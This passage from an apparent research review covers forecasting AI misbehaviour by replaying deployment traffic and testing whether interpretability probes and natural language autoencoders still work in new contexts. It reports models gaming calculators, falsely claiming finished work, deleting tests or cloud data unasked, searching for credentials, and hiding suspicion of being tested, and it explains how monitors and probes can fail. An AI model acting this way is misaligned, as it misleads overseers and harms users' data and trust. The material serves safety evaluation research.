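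The small prefix errors are encouraging for replay. They include the effects of changing what users asked and of switching to another model's history, which together never changed a rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. But GPT-5.2 is closely related to GPT-5.4, and each test covered a single reply in a chat. The group also measured prefix error inside the faulty simulation. If the simulation made the model less likely to misuse the browser, it could also have hidden differences between conversations that lead to that misuse and conversations that don't.

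Later results suggest that environment error remains a problem. The simulated and live rates for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's comparison differed by a median factor of 1.5. The company had also changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. To predict how GPT-5.6 Sol would differ, it simulated both models and compared the simulations. An error that affects both equally cancels:

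$$\log\frac{r_{\text{sim}}(A)}{r_{\text{sim}}(B)} = \log\frac{r(A)}{r(B)} + (e_A - e_B),$$

where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the errors for models A and B on the log scale. This comparison predicted about 30% fewer false claims of completed work. It would mislead if one model reacted more strongly to a flaw in the simulation. OpenAI also saw no calculator hacking from the simulated GPT-5.6 Sol, which is reassuring only if the revised simulation reproduces calculator hacking in a model that does it live.

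### Simulating the tools an agent uses

An agent's environment is much harder to reproduce than ChatGPT's, because a ChatGPT reply often depends on little beyond the conversation. Researchers often can't restore every system an agent used, and if they let an unreleased model act on live systems, it could cause the harm they are trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model play the part of the tools. They used roughly 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees' coding agents for which they had the full state of the code. The tool simulator could draw on four things:

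- the original run, so that a repeated call could return the recorded result, including a failure
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

They tested realism by showing a judge model the shared prefix and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asking which was real. Without aids, the judge picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. But they had tuned the simulator's and the judge's instructions over eight rounds. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer judge picked the simulated run 42% of the time.

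Even if a judge can't tell replayed runs from live ones, agents may misbehave at different rates in the two. OpenAI checked this by having GPT-5.4 continue its own internal coding runs, and describes the resulting misbehaviour rates as matching the live ones "just about, within error bars". There is also some evidence that simulation can predict how misbehaviour changes between models. In simulation, seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, were more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored the live model internally.

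By contrast, a later model was forecast to take fewer unwanted actions than its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for seriously unwanted actions and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. If the models were equally likely to be flagged, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand simulations. However, flags for searching for credentials became more frequent even though the total fell.

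This kind of simulation is weaker for research that edits or steers a run, because the original run helps the simulator most when the new agent does roughly what the old one did. If steering makes the calendar agent repair the date function instead of deleting the test, the simulator has to run the tests on the copied code. That should work well, but if the agent sends a request to an outside service whose state has since changed, the simulator may have to guess the response.

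The chat and coding simulations also stop after one assistant turn, although an agent's turn can contain many tool calls. In preliminary chat experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but it may matter more for agents that work for hours. In an account of incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI writes that useful evaluations should reflect the length of real runs as well as their content.

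### Whether the model recognises a simulation

Evaluation awareness can also distort a resampled run. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. It differs from prefill awareness because a model can accept every earlier turn as its own and still suspect that it is being tested.

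Williams and colleagues compared live traffic, simulated traffic and ordinary tests for GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each conversation and judged whether it came from a test. Second, a monitor looked for reasoning in which the model stated that someone was evaluating its alignment. Third, they measured metagaming, or any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the work.

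| Traffic | Judged to be a test | States that it is being evaluated | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench coding tasks | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The simulated rates were all within a factor of 2.6 of the live rates, while the rates for ordinary tests were much further off. This is expected, since real users' messages have few of the features that give tests away. The judge relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py. The live conversations it mistook for tests often came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

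The result is less clear for agents with simulated tools. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original live traffic. Astra and Sol faced the same tasks, so at least part of Astra's higher rate comes from the model. The live runs came from a mixture of models, so it is impossible to say how much the simulated tools contributed. A cleaner test would compare Astra's simulated runs with its own live ones.

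When OpenAI also removed the tasks on which either model had voiced such suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so openly stated suspicion doesn't explain the improvement. Metagaming was almost equally common in live and simulated runs. In more demanding tests by the UK AI Security Institute, where other models simulated every tool, Astra often considered that its environment might be fake and sometimes correctly pointed out errors in the simulation. The institute does not yet know how much this affected Astra's behaviour.

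All these measures depend on what the model writes. If a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't write that down, only its activations could show the suspicion, and researchers would need a tool that reads them reliably.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Researchers outside AI companies rarely have live prefixes. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, could serve as a substitute. They used recent OpenAI models to resample the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in live traffic.

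The old WildChat conversations worked better than their age suggests. In the main study, which used three models, predictions from them were off by an average factor of 2.44, against 1.75 for recent private conversations. WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. With GPT-5.1, it produced calculator hacking at a rate similar to the live one, although the conversations predate the behaviour.

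Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning. In the main study, the average error on categories related to dishonesty rose from 2.5 to 3.1 when this reasoning was hidden from the grader, but the difference was not statistically significant.

For six categories of behaviour connected with agents, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, Sheahan and Carroll found that WildChat's errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and few resembled an agent's work. Researchers who replay an open-weight model on such data can learn something about how it behaves in chat, but they shouldn't apply the resulting rates to a coding agent.

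### Behaviour too rare to sample

Some of the most important behaviours may never appear in a sample. If a behaviour occurs with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-np}$ when $p$ is small. Setting this to 5% gives

$$e^{-np} = 0.05, \qquad np \approx 3, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If researchers see no cases in $n$ trials, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about $3/n$. If none of 100 continuations of the leap-year run contains a deletion, the rate could still be as high as about 3%. In the GPT-6 Astra simulation, the monitor gave neither model a flag of the highest severity, which is reserved for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. With 54,218 tasks, this limits the rate for each model to about one in 18,000, if the monitor would have caught every case and the tasks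 represent normal use.

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Researchers would need a sample of about 30 million to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Finding an unknown kind of misbehaviour takes more cases than counting a known one, because someone has to notice the pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would find any new kind that occurred at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, and allowing for up to ten new kinds, they could rule out only kinds more common than about 2.9 per 100,000. For a known behaviour, the $3/n$ rule would give a limit of 0.43 per 100,000. They found no new kind in GPT-5.4's live traffic. In their retrospective test, the search would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that is only one example, and the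 behaviour was fairly common.

Researchers can get more cases by sampling risky prefixes more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose 1% of the calendar agent's prefixes involve a failing test close to a deadline. Researchers could draw half their sample from this group, measure the deletion rate in each group separately, and weight the two rates by 1% and 99%. This method gives them many more deletions to study, but it doesn't help with failures that depend on a new tool or a kind of request that no old conversation contains.

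### Applying the same comparison to a probe

Deployment Simulation measures what models write and do, so its results don't show whether activations match. But the same three-way comparison would work for a probe. Let $\bar{s}(X)$ be the average score of a probe during live runs of model X, $\bar{s}(X \to X)$ the average when X continues its own prefixes in replay, and $\bar{s}(X \to Y)$ the average when it continues prefixes from an older model Y. Scores can be negative, so the comparison uses differences instead of logarithms:

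$$\bar{s}(X \to Y) - \bar{s}(X) = \underbrace{[\bar{s}(X \to Y) - \bar{s}(X \to X)]}_{\text{prefix error}} + \underbrace{[\bar{s}(X \to X) - \bar{s}(X)]}_{\text{environment error}}$$

Suppose the averages are 1.2 in live use, 1.1 in replays from the model's own prefixes and 0.4 in replays from the older model's prefixes. Of the 0.8 drop, the environment then accounts for 0.1 and the prefixes for 0.7. Better tool simulation would hardly help, so the researchers should collect more recent prefixes from the model itself. This calculation requires activations from a sample of live calls, so operators have another reason to log some.

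The result depends on where researchers read the probe. At the last token of the prefix, a replay of the model's own conversation contains exactly the tokens the model processed live, so any environment error beyond rounding noise suggests a mistake in rebuilding the state. Later in the turn, the error can grow as simulated tool results start to differ from real ones, so researchers should report it at several points.

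Researchers should also compare the scores separately for runs with and without the behaviour. If the probe gives high scores before deletions and the replay produces fewer deletions, the average score will fall even though the probe responds to each deletion just as it does live. The averages could also match even if the probe scores deletions too low and harmless repairs too high.

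## Checking that a probe or feature means the same in new contexts

Even if a replay reproduces the model's activations exactly, a tool for interpreting them, such as a probe, may not work in a new context. A probe trained on recorded runs uses a direction in the activations that separates the labelled examples. When the format, length, task or role changes, that direction may separate something else or nothing.

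### Why a good probe can stop working

Suppose part of each activation depends on whether the calendar agent is about to delete a test, and another part depends on the format of the prompt. In simplified form,

$$h = p\,u + f\,v + \text{noise},$$

where $p$ is 1 before a deletion and 0 otherwise, $f$ is 1 if tool results arrive as JSON (a structured data format) and 0 if they arrive as plain text, and $u$ and $v$ are directions. If every deletion in the training data came from a scaffold that uses JSON and every harmless edit from one that uses plain text, $p$ and $f$ are always equal. A probe that reads only the format then gets a perfect score. Testing it on further examples from the same collection won't expose the fault, because $p$ and $f$ are equal there too.

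A probe that reads only $u$ can also fail because the model may represent the same property along a different direction later in the run. More varied training data solves the format problem, but it solves this second problem only if a single direction represents the property in every context.

A milder failure occurs when the new context adds the same vector $d$ to every activation. Every score then changes by $w^\top d$, so the threshold is wrong but the ranking of cases is unchanged. The AUROC in the new context helps tell these failures apart. If it stays high, a new threshold is enough. If it falls to about 0.5, the direction no longer separates the cases, and if it falls well below 0.5, the direction has reversed.

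Researchers often train probes for evaluation awareness to distinguish benchmark questions from users' messages, but benchmark questions also tend to have a rigid layout, such as four lettered options, so the probes may detect the layout instead. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from evaluation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by having another model rewrite users' messages as benchmark questions and by adding test items in conversational form. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

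| Prompts | Trained on benchmarks and ordinary chats | Trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test items | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Devbunova matched the lengths of the prompts used to train the first probe, so length does not explain its errors. Rewriting users' messages in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect.

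However, the labels record where a prompt came from, not what the model infers from it. A model might reasonably take a user's question for a test when it is presented as an exam item, so some of the 94.5% may be correct readings of the model's state. The second probe's success is also limited evidence. Its training data included all four groups, so it might fail on a fifth format.

A probe can fail on long inputs even if the activations keep their meaning. Many probes score every token and average the results. If $k$ of $n$ tokens score $s$ and the rest score zero, the average is $ks/n$. Fifty suspicious tokens give an average of $s/10$ in a 500-token prompt but only $s/10{,}000$ in a 500,000-token prompt.

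In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a probe that averaged across tokens to detect cyberattack requests was trained without very long prompts. It missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. A probe that learned how to weight the tokens still missed 87.9% of long attacks. Adding long prompts to its training reduced that miss rate to 1.3%, but training then took 22 times the resources.

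Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids diluting the signal, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. One such probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. A compromise between averaging and using only the top tokens is to score each prompt by its highest weighted average over any ten neighbouring tokens. A probe that did this missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, although it was trained without long prompts. The long prompts were user prompts padded with code, not agent runs, but an agent's context also fills with material unrelated to the event a probe is meant to catch.

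Some probes do stay accurate in new contexts. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) trained probes on school mathematics problems to identify which step of a solution a model had reached. At the best layer, the probes stayed above 85% accuracy for every step on harder mathematics and on general-knowledge questions. The general-knowledge answers used the same step labels as the training data, so this result is stronger evidence that the probes work across subjects than across formats.

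### A web agent that names missing page elements

Aghzal and colleagues tested several interpretability tools on one type of web-agent failure, hallucinated actions. Their agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, worked on live websites for up to ten steps per task. At each step, the scaffold listed the actions available on the page and told the model to choose one. An action counted as hallucinated if it was not on the list. Of the 2,071 actions the agent took in 300 episodes, 32.6% were hallucinated. In one case, the agent had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site. It tried to type into a search box that was not among the options, when it could have clicked a link marked "Shop".

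Many of the invented elements were plausible. When the group converted the model's late-layer activations into their most likely words, the words in hallucinated cases tended to converge on "Search", "Enter", "Find" or "Explore". The model seemed to have selected a general strategy regardless of whether the page allowed it.

The group then trained linear probes to tell hallucinated actions from valid ones, with no episode split between the training and test sets. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.80. Probes at the start of the selector, the part of the action that names the page element, did better. But they did well even at the first layer, so they may have relied partly on the words the agent had just written.

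To test whether the direction affected behaviour, the group steered the model along it, towards the valid side. The best result came from layer 17 at the start of the selector, where steering turned 85.4% of hallucinated actions into valid ones and 7.0% of valid actions into hallucinated ones. Twice that strength fixed no hallucinated actions and turned 96.9% of valid actions into hallucinated ones. At the original error rate, 1,000 actions would include 326 hallucinations. The best setting would fix about 278 of these and create 47 new ones, leaving 95. However, an action counted as fixed if it was on the list, even if it did not help with the task.

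The group then ran the agent on the same 300 tasks, but listed the actions as numbered markdown instead of JSON and asked for answers in the same style. The probes became much less accurate. The table shows what the same steering vector did at three strengths.

| Steering strength | Errors fixed, JSON | Errors fixed, markdown | Valid actions broken, JSON | Valid actions broken, markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
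| 10 | 43.9% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 41.9% | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| 40 | 85.4% | 58.1% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

Assuming the same error rate before steering, the best setting would leave about 184 hallucinations per 1,000 actions with the markdown list, compared with 95 with JSON. The vector still fixed more than half of the errors with markdown, so it captured something that both formats share. The percentages correspond to only about 41 hallucinated actions with JSON and 31 with markdown. The 27-point gap is still unlikely to be chance, but its true size is uncertain.

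The episode-level split could not have revealed this weakness because every episode in it used JSON. An operator who relied on the 0.80 and then updated the scaffold could have lost much of the probe's accuracy without changing the model.

### Why the group could not locate the mechanism

Steering showed that a direction affected the choice, but not which parts of the network produced it. To find those parts, the group disturbed them one at a time, amplifying each layer's feed-forward block, which transforms each token's vector separately, and adding noise to individual attention heads, which carry information between tokens. Most of these changes had little effect. Those that did cause errors often produced strings such as "VA R-1000000000", unlike the natural "Search make, model, or keyword". Changing many components together worked only slightly better. The best of many combinations tripled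 the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved that of three feed-forward blocks, which fixed 8.9% of hallucinations and broke 2.4% of valid actions.

Tests of which part of the prompt was responsible were also inconclusive. When the model had written "Search", noise on the task description left the average probability of that word at 0.67, while noise on the action list reduced it to 0.33. The list therefore mattered, but the group could not tell which of its properties led the model to invent a search box. The source of information also varied between steps, because in about half of the valid steps the agent had used the same element before and could recover the element's name from its history when noise hid the list.

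A sparse autoencoder did not help either. The group used one trained by other researchers, with 131,072 features, and selected the ten features that differed most between hallucinated and valid cases. Most of them promoted words unrelated to the error. The group suggests that autoencoders trained on ordinary text may lack features for concepts that arise when a model acts. But this autoencoder was for layer 27, while steering worked best at layer 17, so one for the earlier layer might have been more informative.

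Finally, the group tried to build the matched pairs that activation patching needs by removing the valid action the agent had chosen and rerunning the model. The model hallucinated in only 38% of these cases, not far above the 32.6% rate for all actions, so removing the chosen action was a poor way to cause the error. The edited runs also diverged from the originals within one step, and the pages the two reached shared only about half of their combined vocabulary.

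The group argues from these results that agents violate two assumptions of standard methods for finding circuits, the subnetworks that carry out a computation. The first, localisability, is that a few components and positions account for the behaviour. This holds well for grammar, where a researcher can change "the keys" to "the key" and trace how the verb changes. The second, stationarity, is that the inputs stay comparable, so that an activation from one case makes sense in another. But an agent's context changes at every step, so activations from two steps have no common baseline.

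Aghzal and colleagues also argue, in an earlier position paper, that an error may begin several steps before it becomes visible. For example, an agent asked to get a footballer's statistics from ESPN may go to Wikipedia instead, carry out many later steps correctly, and still fail. Analysing the final step would then miss the cause.

The argument about stationarity is strongest for comparisons between steps or between runs. Within one recorded prefix, though, replay provides a fixed baseline, which the group used when it added noise. The evidence against localisability is weaker than the evidence of format dependence because it comes from one 7-billion-parameter model and fairly blunt interventions. A better method might find a mechanism that these missed.

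### When a direction reverses during a conversation

A direction can change its meaning within a single context, even when the format stays the same. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues studied this mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions with known answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and gave the model each question twice, once with "Yes" and once with "No" filled in as its reply. A probe trained on the activations at the answer token learned to tell true answers from false ones.

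Their main measure was a margin. If $\phi(q,a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, and $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the true and false answers, then

$$\text{margin} = \sum_q \left[\phi(q,a^+) - \phi(q,a^-)\right].$$

A positive margin means that true answers score higher overall. Each term compares two answers to the same question, so a uniform shift in the scores cancels out. A negative margin therefore suggests that the order has reversed, with false answers scoring higher overall.

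In a first test, the user declared an "opposite day" and the context included two deliberately wrong answers. The margin became negative, even on new questions. The probe may have been detecting which answer the assistant was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. The group therefore trained new probes on both ordinary and opposite-day examples, to find a direction that tracked truth with or without the instruction.

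These sturdier probes also reversed. The group replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written, one about whether the model was conscious and one in which it praised the power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but became negative for questions about each conversation's topic. The model's own accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on chakra questions and from 86.4% to 36.4% on consciousness questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

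The margin depended little on who wrote the conversation and more on the role the model was playing. When the group held a similar conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself, the margin reversed in much the same way. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the margin swung back and forth as the replayed model took each side. It moved much less when the model had written a science-fiction story on request. After the chakra conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers partly restored the margin.

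Lampinen and colleagues attribute these changes to role-play, not to a lasting change in what the model believes. The results fit that reading but don't establish what the probe measured. It may have tracked whatever the current character would assert, since the opposite-day examples ruled this out for only one way a character's assertions can differ from the truth. Either way, researchers can't treat a high score late in a conversation as a sign that the model represents a statement as true.

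Context also affected steering. The group found a direction that made the model more likely to answer "Yes" in an empty context. Steering along it had the opposite effect on chakra questions after the chakra conversation, but worked roughly as expected after the consciousness conversation. Steering that works in one long context may therefore fail in another.

The study used few conversations, and the two main ones were deliberately extreme. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma showed little change, and the opposite-day test was the only one the group could repeat on a model from another family. Nobody has shown that a coding agent's representations reverse in the same way, but the possibility matters for long runs. Suppose the calendar agent's own reasoning over forty steps leads it to treat the leap-year test as obsolete. A dishonesty probe trained on short examples might then give low scores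 to the deletion of the test and the false report that the bug is fixed. An exact replay would reproduce those low scores.

### Descriptions of activations in words

A probe measures one property that researchers chose in advance. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead produces a free description of an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for several of Anthropic's Claude models. Each NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ and writes a short text $z$, and the reconstructor reads only $z$ and tries to recover $h$. Training minimises the average squared error $\|h-\hat{h}\|^2$, where $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

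$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|^2}.$$

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$, and a score of 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so the group first trained both copies on summaries of text written by another Claude model, which gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8 by rewarding the verbalizer for texts that allowed a better reconstruction. About 95% of the training text resembled the general text used to train language models, and the rest came from transcripts of earlier Claude models. Long agent runs by the current model are therefore a new context for an NLA too.

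The group checked some descriptions by other means. Before Claude Opus 4.6 finished a couplet, the NLA indicated that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the description to mention a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering vector, and got the new rhyme about half the time. In another case, a calculation tool was rigged to return 492 when the answer was 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer before calling the tool. A separate method that traces how features influence the output supported this account.

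NLAs also produce false descriptions. One description of a passage about Korean history included the false claim that the passage mentioned a particular chronicle. Training permits such errors because it rewards text that helps the reconstructor, whether or not the text is true. Naming a Korean chronicle helps the reconstructor produce roughly the right kind of activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) generalizes from this, arguing that a sentence can carry enough information to identify an activation while wrongly describing what the activation does.

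Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about its details, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Deleting true claims from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. These tests covered only claims about the text, which researchers can check. Claims about what the model was thinking may be either more reliable or less reliable than these.

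More training does not reliably reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased under the standard method. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made an NLA for Qwen3-8B more accurate by rewarding true claims during a short final stage of training. Rewarding them throughout training made the descriptions vague. They also found that longer training made the NLA worse at revealing a text's historical period and the model's unwritten mathematical reasoning, even as reconstruction improved. A high reconstruction score therefore does not validate an NLA on its own. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) instead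 judges each claim in a description separately.

NLAs are weaker still as evidence about causes. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether NLA descriptions helped predict which prompt edits would change a model's behaviour. They gave no improvement over reading the transcript alone. The descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit changed the behaviour.

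### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

Researchers can also use NLAs to look for a model's unwritten suspicions that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from Opus 4.6's side of each transcript and had another model grade whether the NLA description at each one referred to a test. They counted a transcript as evaluation-aware if any of the 50 descriptions did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the model's grades matched theirs 97% of the time.

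By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, gives rates of 26% on SWE-bench Verified and 16% in a test of destructive actions while coding. The rate was below 1% in real claude.ai conversations from users who had agreed to have their data used for training. Of 50 real transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 2 showed awareness, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

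Because any of 50 descriptions can flag a transcript, the measure would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts if each description had an independent 0.1% chance of a false positive. The measure flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary chats, which implies a false-positive rate there of at most about one description in 5,000. But ordinary chats seldom look like tests, and the two Claude Code cases suggest that the NLA may respond to the topic of testing as well as to a belief that a test is under way.

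The group also tried to change how strongly the model suspected it was being tested. Steering with vectors for evaluation awareness raised or lowered the measured rate as expected. Making prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations tested. These checks support the measure, but neither fully separates the model's belief that it is being tested from the format of the prompt. Rewriting an exam question as a chemist's request for help also removes the exam layout, and steering adds a representation of testing that might appear in an NLA's output whether or not the model believes it is being tested. Rewriting real requests to look like benchmark questions, as in Devbunova's experiment, would be another useful control.

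The measure can also miss awareness. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than the NLA detected it. The passages containing this suspicion were short, so random sampling often missed them, and even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention a test. The group therefore recommends comparing rates between conditions and not treating a rate of 20% as the model's degree of belief that it is being tested.

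### Testing a measurement before using it elsewhere

Researchers should hold out whole kinds of context as well as individual examples. For a probe that detects when the calendar agent is about to delete an inconvenient test, the hold-outs might look like this.

| What changes | Runs to keep out of training |
|---|---|
| Format | All runs with tool results in markdown |
| Scaffold | All runs from one coding tool |
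| Run length | All runs of more than 50 model calls |
| Task | All runs outside libraries for dates and times |
| Role | All runs in which the agent reviews code instead of writing it |

If researchers have data in several formats, they can train a probe on all but one, test it on the one they left out, and repeat this for each format. They should report the worst result as well as the average. Testing on five new formats with 200 examples each is usually more informative than testing on one with 1,000, because the results then cover more than one new format.

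Checking a probe in new contexts also requires controls that share the surface text but lack the property the probe is meant to detect. For a probe meant to detect an agent deleting a failing test to hide the failure, a good control is a run in which the user asks the agent to remove an obsolete test. The command is the same, but the agent is not hiding a failure. Another control should keep the property and change the text, for instance a run in which the agent hides the failure by marking the test to be skipped. If the probe flagged 92% of unwanted deletions, 88% of requested deletions and 11% of improper skips, it would mostly be detecting the deletion command, even if it had scored well in the original test.

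Researchers should plot a probe's accuracy by turn. Suppose a probe is 95% accurate on examples from the first ten turns and 50% accurate on examples from after turn 60. If 90% of the test examples come from the first group and the rest from the second, its combined accuracy is still 90.5%. Researchers can also train a separate probe for each stretch of a run and compare the directions. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) did this for a direction that tracks agreement in a discussion and found that it shifted systematically with the turn number, which was a reason to train one probe on all turns. Small samples also make directions differ, so researchers should compare two probes trained on separate halves of the same stretch as a baseline.

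A steering vector needs the same kind of test, such as the one in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026). The paper derives a direction for tool calls from simple paired prompts, then applies it without refitting to decisions in full agent runs, where the task, history and available tools are different. It uses a random vector of the same length as a control, because any large enough disturbance may change what a model does.

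After any change to the scaffold, researchers should repeat these tests before they trust new scores. Rerunning the agent on a fixed set of tasks, as Aghzal and colleagues did, is safer than converting old transcripts to the new format, because the model might not have written the same history in that format. Some of the new labelled runs should come from deployment, since live traffic includes formats that no test set does. For an NLA, researchers can check the claims in its descriptions against facts in the new transcripts, such as file names and tool results. If fewer of these claims are true than before, researchers should also put less trust in its descriptions of the agent's reasoning.

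## Testing causes by editing a recorded run and resuming it

A probe can accurately measure what researchers intend it to, even if what it measures has no effect on the agent's choices. To test whether it does, researchers change one thing in the recorded run, such as a tool's output, a sentence of the model's reasoning or an activation. They then resume the run many times and compare the results with unedited resumptions from the same point.

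### Why researchers need unedited resumptions

Suppose the calendar agent deleted the test in the recorded run but repairs the date function when the run is edited and resumed. The agent might have repaired the function on a second try even without the edit, so the edit may not have caused the repair.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured how often agents recover without help. They had small models do back-office tasks for a simulated shop and kept 62 failed runs that almost always failed again when restarted from their first irreversible action. When they restarted these runs at random steps without changing the agent's action, 27.7% succeeded.

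Other models then proposed one replacement action for each run. Canale and Soulis scored each proposal by its success rate over five continuations, minus the success rate of five continuations that kept the original action at the same step. Subtracting this baseline reduced the best model's apparent gain only from 55.8 to 51.3 points, because continuations from the steps it chose rarely succeeded with the original action. The baseline mattered more in individual cases. In one run, none of the five continuations with a corrected refund succeeded, while three of the five with the original action did. The correction may have done harm, but five continuations of each kind are too few to tell.

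Resuming a run also redraws every later decision. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, points out that this can make an irrelevant early step look important, because the later step that mattered is redrawn too. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, illustrates this with a four-step chain in which an agent looks up a record and a later tool call acts on it, correctly 90% of the time. In a run that scored 1, redrawing either an irrelevant first step or the lookup lowers the average score to 0.5.

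The confusion comes from comparing resumptions with the recorded score. Researchers can avoid it by comparing resumptions that start just before a step with resumptions that start just after it. In Mahale's chain, the average score is 0.5 whether resumptions start before or after the irrelevant step. Keeping the recorded lookup raises the average by 0.45, from 0.5 to 0.95.

A result of zero can also be misleading, because if the model is certain of an action, redrawing it gives the same action every time. Researchers then have to force a different action to test whether the original one mattered. Causes can interact, too. If a run fails only when two steps both go wrong, correcting either one rescues it, so each seems fully responsible. Shah divides the credit by averaging each step's contribution over different combinations of fixed and redrawn steps. This gave the right answer on artificial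 examples with known causes, but Shah did not test it on real tools with side effects.

### Restoring the environment

To continue a run beyond the next action, researchers need a working copy of its environment. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes a system that saves the conversation, the tools' state and the agent's memory, so that researchers can start several branches from one point. If researchers can't save the real tools' state, they have to simulate the tools, which introduces errors.

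Even a careful snapshot can leave something out. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) restored 24 saved states of an agent benchmark in which tools failed at random. A fixed script took the agent's place, so no model added randomness. Runs resumed from the same state always matched one another, but they differed from the live continuation in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots lacked the random number generator's position, which determined which calls would fail. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that too, every resumed run matched the live one.

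Comparing copies with each other could not have exposed this fault. Comparing final grades would not have either, because the script retried failed calls and the grades always matched. Researchers therefore need to compare some unedited resumptions with the live run, step by step. With a real model, individual continuations will differ, so they can compare how often the model takes each action.

An edit can also make the recorded history contradict the state of the agent's environment. Suppose researchers remove the calendar agent's deletion of the leap-year check from its history, but the check is still missing from the file. The agent then faces a situation that is very unlikely to arise in live deployment. Researchers can use this design to test how the agent responds to a different account of the past while the files stay the same. To measure the full effect of the deletion, they have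 to restore the run to its state before the deletion and prevent it from happening.

### Where to cut and what to change

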